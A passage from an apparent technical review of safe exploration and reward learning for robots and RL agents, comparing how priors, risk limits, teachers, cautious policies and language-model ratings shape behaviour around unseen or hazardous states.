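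The weight for grass is also odd. If the drives had contained no information about grass or mud, both would have had a mean of −0.6. Grass ended up higher, at −0.258, although the driver was trying to avoid it. The model tends to give more reward to terrains that appear more often in the demonstrations, so a few short stretches on grass may have raised its weight.

The entropy rule is also sensitive to ε. Ellis and colleagues report that with ε at 0.05, the uniform version gives grass and mud the same weight of −2, so the robot has no reason to prefer grass. They take this as a sign that an informed prior is important. Only an ε between about 0.019 and 0.026 would give the lowest weight to mud but not to grass, and a designer has no obvious way to find that interval without already knowing which terrain is dangerous.

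Even with a well-chosen ε, entropy is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't depend on how bad the possible weights are. Suppose a terrain has a 50% chance of having the worst possible weight, −2, and a 50% chance of having a weight of 1. Its entropy is only 0.5, so the rule would use the mean of −0.5, whereas the CVaR over the worst 5% would be −2.

In scenario 1, the robot spent 31%, 21% and 6% of its time in mud when the weight for mud was 0, −0.687 and −1.253, respectively. The 0 was a starting value, the −0.687 came mostly from the range of allowed weights, and the −1.253 presumably reflects the preferences built into the Dirichlet prior, whose parameters Ellis and colleagues do not report. The experiment is good evidence that the value a designer gives to unseen terrain changes where a robot drives. It doesn't test whether detecting uncertainty makes the robot safer, because it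 never triggered that part of the method.

### Lava and the worst case

Ellis and colleagues credit the idea of avoiding unfamiliar terrain to inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that method, the robot learns from the engineer's reward function instead of demonstrations, which leaves its prior on the reward weight for lava unchanged.

The remaining uncertainty about lava has no effect on a robot that plans with the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of reward functions from the posterior and have the robot plan for the worst of them. The robot chooses the trajectory with the largest total of

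min_w w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s, w is one of the sampled sets of weights, and the total runs over the states along the trajectory. The minimum can come from a different sample at each step. This is more cautious than picking one worst reward function for the whole trajectory, and it worked substantially better in their tests.

They suspect the cause is the limited number of samples. On a map with four unfamiliar terrains, for example, each terrain might get a very low weight in one sample out of ten, independently of the others. Only one sample in 10,000 would then give low weights to all four at once. But a set of 50 samples would almost always contain at least one low weight for each terrain, which is enough for the step-by-step version.

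Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot must cross either gravel or sand, and the reward weight of each could be anywhere between −1 and 1. If the programmer measures rewards relative to gravel, gravel always scores 0 and sand could score −2, so the robot chooses gravel. If the programmer measures them relative to sand, the robot chooses sand, even though its beliefs are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Comparing with the robot's behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. When they gave the starting state a fixed value instead, a highly uncertain robot tended to stay where it was.

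In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easier version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In the harder version, it had no separate feature for lava and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their robot avoided lava reliably in the easier version and still outperformed a robot that followed the written reward literally in the harder one.

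The robot had more trouble when it received a classifier's labels instead of the raw data. The classifier had labels only for dirt, grass and the target, so it gave every lava cell one of those, sometimes "target". The robot applied its prior over weights to these labels, so it could not tell that the lava cells were unfamiliar. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test map, some new cells matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The robot avoided those cells and went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

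A wide prior helps only if it includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that represents terrain as red, green and blue values and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Probably no choice of weights would describe what the engineer wants, however evenly the prior is spread. The robot must also know how the engineer chose her reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats the set of reward functions she could have chosen as known. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that designers wrote separately for several environments. This adds evidence and can reduce the number of terrains that no designer considered.

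### What unseen terrain is worth

Every method must assign some value to terrain the robot has no evidence about. For example, a robot might be able to cross either grass of known weight or an equally long stretch of unseen terrain whose weight is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0 or 1.

A risk-neutral robot treats the unseen terrain as average and gives it a weight of −0.5. It leaves the grass whenever grass is worth less than that, however bad the unseen terrain might be. In the red-and-white grid, the risk-neutral policy of Brown and colleagues also took a shorter route through red cells whose penalty was unknown.

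If a robot learns a single estimate of the reward, how it ranks unseen terrain depends on that terrain's starting weight. If the starting weight is 0, the robot prefers the unseen terrain to any grass with a negative weight, which is why the maximum entropy robot in the village ranked mud above grass. Adding a uniform prior and looking for the most probable reward function doesn't solve this. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the most probable reward function can be a better choice than the posterior mean, because the mean includes many reward functions that don't fit the demonstrations. But on unseen terrain every value fits equally well, so the result depends on where the search began. Lazzati and Metelli call methods that pick an arbitrary fitting reward "best-case" methods, because they generalise well only if that reward is the right one.

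A strongly risk-averse robot gives the unseen terrain a weight of −2 and never prefers it to grass. This protects it from lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one. If every route crosses some unfamiliar ground, the robot can only minimise the number of unfamiliar steps, because a puddle and a lava field have the same worst case. Its caution also depends on the range of rewards the designer chose. Lazzati and Metelli show that without a limit on the rewards, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the robot has no basis for choosing between policies.

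To improve on these values, the robot needs new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose where the next demonstration starts, to reduce its uncertainty or improve its performance as much as possible. A robot could also explore for itself, but a uniform prior can prevent that. In the bridge-crossing experiment of Mitta and colleagues, an explorer with a uniform prior gets stuck.

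## Does a stronger prior make exploration safer?

When an agent learns from demonstrations, the demonstrator takes the risk. An agent that explores for itself has to try an action, such as crossing a bridge, to find out whether it is safe, and the agent's prior helps determine whether it ever tries.

### Same mean, different concentration

Suppose two agents start with a probability of 0.5 that crossing a bridge does harm. The first has a Beta(1, 1) prior, equivalent to one imaginary harmful crossing and one safe one. The second has a Beta(10, 10) prior, equivalent to ten of each. After five safe crossings, the first agent's estimate is 1/7, or 0.14, and the second's is 10/25, or 0.40. The first agent needs four safe crossings to bring its estimate below 0.2, and the second needs 31.

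The more concentrated prior protects better against a lucky run. If the bridge really does harm three times in ten, four crossings in a row will be safe 24% of the time, but 31 in a row only about once in 60,000 attempts. But the agent has to make those crossings itself, and on a bridge that bad, 31 crossings would do harm about nine times.

A more concentrated prior also makes an agent slower to learn that an action is harmful. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both give a 0.10 chance of harm. After three harmful crossings in a row, the first estimate rises to 0.31 and the second only to 0.13.

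*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives each transition a range of probabilities and a range of strengths, counted in imaginary samples, instead of a single concentration. If the observed frequency falls outside the range of probabilities, the method updates with the lowest strength, and otherwise with the highest. Suppose the range for harm is 0.1 to 0.5 and the strength is between 2 and 20. After five safe crossings, the observed frequency of harm is 0, which is outside the range, so the upper end drops to 0.14. If one of the five crossings is harmful, the frequency is within the range, so the upper end drops only to 0.44. The method can also cap the accumulated strength. In one test, the experimenters swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state chain partway through learning, and a lower cap led to faster recovery. However, the method explores optimistically,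 so it doesn't protect the agent during learning.

A prior so concentrated that no evidence can move it amounts to a ban. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, treat prohibition as this limiting case in a model of agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Later experience can't weaken a prohibition, which also means it can't correct a mistaken one.

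### From a belief to a list of permitted actions

Mitta and colleagues' risk-aware cautious reinforcement learning (RCRL) shows how a prior over transitions can control exploration. It uses no demonstrations and assumes that the agent can see nearby unsafe states.

RCRL runs two learners side by side. One uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, to find actions with a high return. The other keeps a Dirichlet belief for each state-action pair and limits which actions the first learner can choose.

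The second learner estimates the risk of each available action over the next m steps, where m is at most the number of steps the agent can see ahead. The estimate assumes that the agent acts cautiously after the first move, so the risk of a new manoeuvre is the risk of trying it once and then retreating. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a beginner learning to fly a remote-control helicopter, who lifts off slightly, lands at once and repeats this until the controls feel familiar.

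To estimate the variance of this risk, the learner calculates how much the risk would change if each transition probability were slightly different, and combines those changes with the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet beliefs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides separate evidence that the spread matters. It reports that shields, filters that block dangerous actions, can violate safety when they rely on single estimates of learned probabilities. Its own shield allows for a set of plausible probabilities around each estimate.

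RCRL combines the mean and the variance in an upper bound:

Φ = mean risk + √(variance × C / (1 − C))

C is the confidence the agent requires, between 0 and 1. The Cantelli inequality guarantees that the risk is at most Φ with probability at least C, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound adds one standard deviation at C = 0.5, two at 0.8 and three at 0.9. The agent may take an action only if Φ is at most Φmax, a limit the designer sets. Among the permitted actions, it usually picks one with a high Q-value, using the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

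If no action meets the limit, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk, regardless of the variance.

C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the agent becomes less cautious there. But C depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action. Suppose an action has five equally likely outcomes under the prior, one of them unsafe. Its mean risk is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With a limit of 0.33, RCRL forbids this action while C is above 0.4 and permits it once C falls below that, even if the agent has never tried it.

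The variance gives concentration a second effect. The table compares two invented priors for an action with the same mean risk.

| Prior counts (harm, no harm) | Mean risk | Φ at C = 0.9 | Harmless moves until the mean falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 15 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 84 |
| 8, 120 | 0.0625 | 0.13 | 672 |

With a limit of 0.15, an agent that requires 90% confidence takes the action immediately under the concentrated prior but not under the other. With a limit of 0.01, it rejects the action under both priors, and the concentrated prior takes eight times as much evidence to overturn. A more concentrated prior therefore makes the agent more willing to act if the prior mean is below the limit, and slower to abandon its caution if the mean is above it.

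Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but only if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. An agent that refuses dangerous actions won't meet this condition.

### The slippery bridge

The main experiment takes place on a 20 × 20 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and has to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. Each action works as intended 96% of the time, and each of the other four happens instead 1% of the time. The agent sees two steps ahead and estimates risk over two steps. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe cell or has taken 400 steps.

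Mitta and colleagues tested three priors, which give the intended move a weight of 1, 12 or 96 and every other outcome a weight of 1. With five actions, the agent therefore initially puts the chance of slipping in any particular direction at 20%, 6.25% or 1%, and the true chance is 1%. A second version of the task adds diagonal moves, for a total of nine actions.

Each row of the table gives averages over ten agents. The runs lasted 500 episodes, or 1,500 where marked with an asterisk. "Unsafe" counts the episodes that ended in an unsafe cell, and the episodes missing from each total ran out of time.

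| Weight on intended move | Risk limit | Crossings, 5 actions | Unsafe, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Unsafe, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| 1* | 0.01 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| 96 | 0.0033 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
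| Q-learning alone* | – | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

Caution didn't slow learning in most of these runs. With five actions, Q-learning alone took between 300 and 1,500 episodes to find a near-optimal route, and sometimes never found one. Every RCRL set-up except the uniform prior with the 0.01 limit found one within about 300 episodes. Q-learning ended so many early episodes in unsafe cells that it rarely reached the other side of the bridge, where the reward was.

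The three priors differ in both mean and concentration. With five actions, their weights add up to 5, 16 and 100, and the estimated chance of a slip falls as the total rises. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a firmer belief from that of a more optimistic one. A test of concentration alone would compare weights of 12 and 1 with weights of 96 and 8, which give the same probabilities.

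### Why the accurate prior was less safe

With a limit of 0.01 and five actions, agents with the middle prior entered unsafe cells 0.5 times in 500 episodes, compared with 14.4 times for agents with the accurate prior.

The middle prior overstates the danger of slipping. Beside one unsafe cell, an agent with this prior estimates a 6.25% chance of slipping into it on the next move, well above the limit. An agent with the accurate prior estimates 1%, which is right at the limit, so a few harmless moves can bring its estimate below that. In the recorded paths, agents with the accurate prior regularly passed through a cell next to an unsafe one, while agents with the middle prior went one cell further before turning, so that a single slip could not take them into an unsafe cell.

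The agents with the accurate prior stayed within the limit, which applies to each decision rather than to a whole episode. Their 14.4 failures in 500 episodes amount to a rate of 2.9%, about what three moves beside an unsafe cell would produce at a 1% risk each. A designer who wanted a failure rate below 1% per crossing would have to set a lower limit.

In another run, Mitta and colleagues combined the accurate prior with a stricter limit of 0.0033. Failures fell to 1.1 and crossings rose to 421.3, compared with 384.6 for the middle prior at 0.01. The agents in this run also learned fastest, within about 150 episodes. The middle prior's error had acted as an unplanned safety margin, and the stricter limit gave nearly the same protection with more crossings. A limit is also easier to check than the amount of protection a mistaken belief provides.

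### The stuck explorer

Agents with the uniform prior and a limit of 0.01 crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in their first 500 episodes. Even after 1,500 episodes, more than half had not settled on a near-optimal route.

Under a uniform prior, "left" is no more likely to move the agent left than anywhere else, so every action has the same estimated risk when the agent first reaches a cell next to an unsafe one. The one-step risk is 0.20, far above the limit, so the agent enters safety mode and picks one of the five actions at random. If the move turns out harmless, the estimated risk of that action falls to 1/6, or 0.17, while the other four stay at 0.20. That action now has the lowest estimated risk, so the agent will choose it every time it returns to the cell.

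After 95 harmless repetitions, the action's estimated mean risk falls to 0.01, which meets the limit, but the estimates for the other actions are still 0.20, so the agent still has only one permitted action. In one run, an agent stayed put the first time it reached a particular cell. From then on, whenever it was in that cell, it stayed until it slipped off, and it visited that cell far more often than any other.

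The other two priors avoid this because they already favour the intended move. Under the middle prior, a step away from the unsafe cell has an estimated risk of 0.0625 and a step towards it 0.75. Safety mode then moves the agent away from the unsafe cell, although both risks are above the limit.

The strict limit also failed to keep the uniform-prior agents safe. They entered unsafe cells in 28% of episodes, compared with 11% at the looser limit of 0.33, even though the longer runs gave them more time to learn. A likely cause is that they lingered, since an agent that stays beside an unsafe cell until it slips has a one-in-four chance of slipping into it.

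*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that safe exploration is almost impossible when the environment model is completely unknown. The agents on the bridge could see the unsafe cells, but this helped little when they didn't know which action would move them away from those cells.

Mitta and colleagues describe a second problem, which can occur with any prior. If the limit is strict enough, the agent may never test some actions that belong to the best policy, because their estimated risk starts above the limit and stays there. They regard this as intended behavior, since an agent that must avoid actions it considers too dangerous may be unable to explore everywhere.

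Ordinary exploration has a similar weakness. *Priors Matter* (2025) notes that an agent may never try the best action if its upper bound on that action's value is too tight, and may try an action too often if the bound is too loose. A loose bound is preferable when failed attempts do little harm, but next to an unsafe cell, the extra attempts may be what the designer most wants to prevent.

One possible remedy is to consider what the agent could learn from an action, which RCRL's fallback ignores, as well as how risky the action looks. In *Weight a moment*, Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026) extend an older method for estimating the value of information so that it also accounts for risk. They report that it performed better in simulations than a matched method without Bayesian beliefs, though they didn't design it for the problem on the bridge.

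### Setting the limit and the prior together

In RCRL, the effect of a 0.01 risk limit depends on the prior, because the agent compares the limit with risk estimates that start from the prior. The middle prior with this limit was the safest combination when the agent had five actions, but it almost stopped the agent from crossing when it had nine. On average, the nine-action agents succeeded in only 17.6 of 500 episodes and ran out of time in about 468.

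Both versions used the same weights, but spreading them over nine outcomes changed the belief. The agent estimates a 5% (1/20) chance of slipping in any one direction, while the true chance is 0.5%. The prior now overstates this risk tenfold, up from about sixfold with five actions. Diagonal slips can also land the agent in more unsafe cells. Next to a straight edge, three of the nine possible cells are unsafe, so the agent estimates a 15% chance of slipping over the edge, when the true chance is 1.5%.

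Mitta and colleagues suggest that the limit was too low, and their results at 0.33 support this. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased successful crossings from 17.6 to 444.7 and failures from 14.5 to 38.9. The higher limit was therefore much safer per successful crossing, with about one failure for every eleven successes, compared with almost one for every success at the lower limit.

With nine actions, even the prior with a weight of 96 is no longer exact, since it implies a 7.7% total chance of slipping when the true chance is 4%. It still performed well, so the prior doesn't have to be exact, but a designer who changes the list of actions should recalculate the probabilities that the weights imply.

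A third setting, the number of steps over which the agent adds up risk, interacts with these two. In a Pac-Man game with a uniform prior and a limit of 0.33, an agent that looked two steps ahead needed 311 episodes to bring its overall success rate above 75%, and the ghost caught it 77 times. An agent that looked three steps ahead needed 275 episodes and was caught 68 times. Each result comes from only one agent. Mitta and colleagues caution that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so it may have helped in the same way a lower limit would.

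### Caution first or boldness first?

The designer could also change the settings as the agent learns, but researchers disagree about the direction. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its shield's safety threshold constant, but suggests that future work could start with a permissive shield to encourage exploration and then tighten it. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) instead make the agent cautious at first and less so later. Their agent starts with independent Dirichlet priors on the transitions. It judges each action by a low quantile of its posterior value while data are scarce, and moves to higher quantiles as data accumulate, especially for state-action pairs it has rarely visited.

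RCRL also becomes less cautious with experience, but it does this by lowering its confidence requirements, which only removes the penalty for uncertainty. This never makes an untried action attractive, and it has no effect in safety mode. Raising the quantile for rarely visited state-action pairs could draw an agent away from an action it keeps repeating.

It could also draw the agent towards a real hazard that it has sensibly avoided. Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration for a related reason. They want to control epistemic risk, but some actions are harmful however well the agent understands them. Starting cautiously makes sense in both cases because the agent's estimates are least reliable at first. A permissive start is hard to justify on a real bridge but reasonable in a simulator, where the agent can restart after a mistake.

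## Where can an informative safety prior come from?

On the slippery bridge, agents whose priors favoured the intended move learned to cross, while many with a uniform prior got stuck. Mitta and colleagues chose those priors by hand, and a designer also chose the Dirichlet prior over terrain that Ellis and colleagues used. Choosing priors by hand is practical for three terrains or five actions, but a household robot may meet tens of thousands of pairs of objects. Researchers have therefore tried to build safety priors from existing knowledge.

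### Earlier tasks in the same place

Some actions, such as driving into a wall, are mistakes whatever the task. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build a prior over state-action pairs without demonstrations. Their agent first learns Q-values for several tasks that share a layout and differ only in their rewards. For each pair and each task, the method calculates how far the action falls short of the best action in that state, as a fraction of the best action's value. It then multiplies the average of these gaps by their normalised entropy, which is 1 when the gap is the same in every task and lower otherwise. The method labels an action undesirable if the product exceeds a threshold, which was 0.35 in the first experiment.

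The gaps in this table are invented.

| Gap in each of four tasks | Average gap | Entropy | Product | Undesirable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.42 | Yes |

The entropy correctly excludes an action that is bad for only one task. But the formula marks the action in the last row as undesirable, even though it is the best choice in two of the four tasks.

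The method then infers the reward of each undesirable pair from Q-values in the same way as ValueWalk, and gives all other pairs a reward of 0. The agent learns a separate set of Q-values from these rewards and uses it as the prior. When the agent explores a new task, it rejects actions with a below-average prior value 95% of the time and draws another at random.

Karimpanal and colleagues derive a formula for how much this helps. If one of four actions is unsafe and the prior identifies every unsafe action, unsafe exploratory moves fall to 5% of their usual frequency. If the prior identifies 90% of unsafe actions, these moves fall to about 18% of their usual frequency.

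On a 21 × 24 grid with four known goals, most of the actions that the method marked led into obstacles. An agent with this prior hit fewer obstacles while learning to reach a fifth goal, and it learned faster. The prior also reduced unsafe contacts in two harder simulations. In one of these, a competing algorithm with an explicit constraint function was much safer but performed poorly at the task.

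However, some agent has to learn the earlier tasks first, colliding with obstacles as it does. The prior also depends on the map. When Karimpanal and colleagues added or removed obstacles, the old prior was a better starting point for learning a new one than no prior. When they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right, it was slightly worse than no prior. They measured the error in the prior's values, so the test doesn't show how many collisions the outdated prior would have caused.

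### A teacher who can take over

García and Fernández put their prior on states. In their method, policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning (PI-SRL), an automatic controller acts as a teacher and takes over whenever the agent reaches a state unlike any it has stored. The controllers in their experiments could do the task safely but not well.

The agent begins with an empty memory, so at first the teacher makes every decision. Each time the teacher acts in an unknown state, the agent stores the state and action as a pair. In a simulated parking task, the teacher rarely had to act after 40 to 50 attempts, and the car never crashed during this stage. The approach also solved the helicopter problem described earlier, with a memory limited to about 50,000 pairs instead of 600,000.

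An agent that only copies a mediocre teacher will also be mediocre, so in a second stage it adds random noise to the stored actions and keeps changes that lead to better results. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent returns to a known state. In the parking task, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no crashes but improved the reward only slightly. Noise of 0.09 gave the highest total reward, about 29% above the teacher's average, but the car crashed in 78.8 of 500 attempts. With ten times more noise, crashes increased further and the reward fell. García and Fernández acknowledge that PI-SRL is completely safe only if the agent stops after the first stage.

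A teacher that never fails can still be a risky starting point for exploration if it succeeds by a narrow margin. In a pole-balancing task with high noise, 126 of 243 failures came in the first 4,000 of 12,000 attempts. Some of the states learned from the teacher were close to failure, so small changes could topple the pole. The agent later found behaviour that stayed further from failure.

PI-SRL assumes that similar states call for similar actions and that the teacher's advice is still sound outside the recorded region. It also needs conditions to stay roughly the same. When García and Fernández increased the random disturbance to the car's steering from 0.1 to 0.3, the car hit the wall repeatedly under the copied policy, even with no exploration noise, and the agent could not have told from the stored cases that they no longer applied.

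PI-SRL can also be too cautious. In the grid used by Karimpanal and colleagues, it started out slightly better than their method but hardly improved afterwards.

### A cautious policy with a budget for harm

Wendl and colleagues replace PI-SRL's distance from known states with a prediction of harm. Their cautious policy keeps harm within a limit under every plausible model of the environment. For many of the experiments, they trained this policy in simulators with varied physics. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, for example, they varied the pole's length by up to 0.1 in either direction and penalised actions whose outcomes differed between versions.

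Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds three quantities:

1. the harm that has already occurred in the episode;
2. the expected harm from taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy from then on;
3. a penalty for the model's uncertainty about what will happen along the way.

If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and the forecast is 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the agent goes ahead. With a penalty of 4, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The penalty shrinks as the agent collects data, so the agent can gradually do more things that the cautious policy would avoid.

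The bold policy trains inside the learned model, where its mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned. This encourages the agent to find good routes that don't trigger a takeover. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain, because data from those states can widen the range of behaviour the agent may safely try.

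Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action, that noise is Gaussian, and that the true environment always lies within the set of plausible models. The guarantee limits only expected harm, so a budget of 10 would allow a 10% chance of an accident that causes 100 units of harm. The paper leaves limits on particular dangerous states to future work.

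In practice, the researchers estimate uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, the penalty will be too small and the agent will hand over too late.

In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the training simulator's, SOOPER always stayed within its budget and did at least as well as every competing method that stayed within budget. The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained policy and stayed within its budget throughout learning. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used less of the budget than a crash at speed. Wendl and colleagues also trained the cautious policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator, and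 SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

A policy prior can also guide the agent toward its goal. In one task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and started from a policy trained on the larger one. Versions that learned from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes. A version that started from the same policy but used a hand-written emergency brake as its fallback stayed within budget and learned more slowly.

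The paper also tests imperfect priors. SOOPER reached similar final performance from three policies with different degrees of caution, and it stayed within budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected controls that ranged from −1 to 1. But all of these starting policies were cautious enough for the conditions they met. The tests show that experience can reduce excess caution, but they provide little evidence about starting policies that are confident where they should be cautious.

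### General knowledge from a language model

Most people know without a demonstration that a cup of water shouldn't go near a laptop. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) takes this kind of knowledge from ChatGPT, which listed household objects and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or fire. The final table covers 338 kinds of object from kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages. The prior is the probability that two objects are safe together, regardless of the distance between them.

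Human data supply the effect of distance. A person moved objects around other objects on a table in seven videos, each lasting between 30 seconds and two minutes, with instructions to move naturally and safely. From these, a small neural network learned how often the person brought one object within a given distance of another. Chen and colleagues multiply the two parts to get a score they call viability:

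viability = P(closer than d | safe, objects) × P(safe | objects)

Suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.4, and the person held the cup within 20 cm of the laptop for 10% of the recording. Then the viability at 20 cm is 0.04. If the person was within 50 cm for 60% of the recording, the viability at that distance is 0.24. In the robot trials, the planner kept far enough away for viability to stay above 0.1.

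Bayes' rule would also divide by how often the objects come within that distance, safely or not. Measuring that frequency would require unsafe examples, so the method leaves it out. Chen and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that the frequency doesn't depend on what the objects are, since a robot can move anything anywhere. The resulting score can rank situations by risk, but it isn't the probability of an accident.

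With this formula, a prior of 0 would make a pair unsafe at every distance. To prevent this, the method raises the prior as the objects move apart:

adjusted prior = 1 − exp(−0.5d) × (1 − prior)

Here d is in metres. A prior of 0 becomes 0.10 at 20 cm and 0.39 at 1 m, so with a threshold of 0.1, the robot must stay at least 21 cm away even if the videos suggest that a smaller distance is safe. More videos would improve the estimate of how people use distance, but they would never reduce the weight of ChatGPT's rating. Someone therefore has to notice a wrong rating and change it, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating enough data can correct a mistaken prior.

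For objects that don't appear in the videos, the method relies mainly on the ratings. It uses image features to match each object in view to the most similar one in its table. The network trained on the videos may also generalise between similar objects, such as scissors and shears. An object missing from both sources, such as a drone in the robot trials, gets the rating of whatever it most resembles. That rating could be wrong if a harmless object looks like a hazardous one or, more dangerously, if a hazardous object looks like a harmless one.

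To test the ratings, Chen and colleagues filmed a robot's view as it carried a cup towards five places on a set of shelves and five in a kitchen, then asked 17 people to rank the videos by risk. They report that the method agreed with people about the safest and riskiest options in both scenes, giving 4 correct answers out of 4. ChatGPT in its slower "thinking" mode got 9 out of 12, but it saw only the first and last frame of each video.

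One of the four correct answers is doubtful. The paper's appendix shows that the method rated the shelf with stationery safest, but the scores the paper gives ChatGPT and Gemini on the same question make sense only if people chose the shelf with a notepad. If they did, the method got three out of four right.

In the robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky the robot's movements looked in 16 scenarios, which gave 224 ratings per method.

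| Method | Best possible rating | One of the two best ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model with a conventional planner | 134 (60%) | 196 (88%) |
| Person controlling the robot | 62 (28%) | 191 (85%) |
| Diffusion policy | 14 (6%) | 29 (13%) |
| Vision-language-action model | 13 (6%) | 31 (14%) |

The last two methods learned to control the robot from about 30 human demonstrations. The large gap suggests that the risk model produces movements people consider safe, but the methods also differed in how they planned. Comparing the risk model with a conventional planner that keeps a fixed safety distance would have better tested what the prior contributed. The raters also judged how risky the movements looked, so they may have preferred the robot's path to the person's only because it kept a wider distance.

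### Safe demonstrations of other tasks

People who drive to different places still follow the same traffic rules. CoCoRL uses safe demonstrations of several tasks to limit what an agent may do in a new one. It describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for features such as speeding or driving too close to another car, and permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated policies' totals.

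In an invented example, one driver speeds for four minutes per trip and never tailgates, a second tailgates for four minutes and never speeds, and a third does neither. All three are within the rules. The table shows how CoCoRL would classify some new policies.

| Minutes speeding | Minutes tailgating | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes, the average of the first two drivers |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, but only because of the third driver |
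| 3 | 3 | No |

The policy in the last row may be legal. It is safe if the rule allows up to four minutes each of speeding and tailgating, but not if the rule allows four minutes in total, and the demonstrations fit both rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that CoCoRL can't be less cautious without further assumptions, because for every policy it excludes, some set of rules fits the demonstrations and forbids that policy. CoCoRL doesn't assume that less speeding or tailgating is safer, so without the third driver, it would reject the policy in the second row even though that policy involves less of both.

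The safety guarantee applies to the true averages. When the agent estimates them from recorded trips, it may exceed the limits slightly, and halving the tolerated excess takes four times as many trips.

The paper tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, including when the goals or the reliability of the agent's movements changed. Three versions of IRL broke the limits, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. Choosing the best demonstrated policy was safe for new goals but not when the agent's movements became more reliable.

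In a driving simulator, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns at a junction, and the test was to go straight. CoCoRL drove safely but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With fewer, it sometimes found no permitted policy, so the car stopped in front of the junction and earned nothing. IRL mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with its reward.

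CoCoRL would also have kept the robot in the village out of the mud if mud was on its list of features. Every demonstrated policy spent no time in mud, so any weighted average of their time in mud is also zero. If mud wasn't on the list, the method would place no limit on it. An unsafe demonstration causes a similar problem because it extends the permitted set to include behaviour that breaks the rules.

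### Comparing the sources

The methods differ most in what they do when they have no direct evidence about a state-action pair.

| Source of the prior | With no direct evidence | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | Explores normally | Collisions while learning those tasks | Obstacles have moved, or an action was bad for only some goals |
| Teacher | Teacher acts | A teacher on call throughout learning | A similar state needs a different action |
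| Cautious policy | Hands over once forecast harm reaches the budget | A good simulator or recorded data | The models agree but are wrong |
| Language model | Uses the rating of the most similar object | Automated ratings and a few short videos | The rating or the match is wrong |
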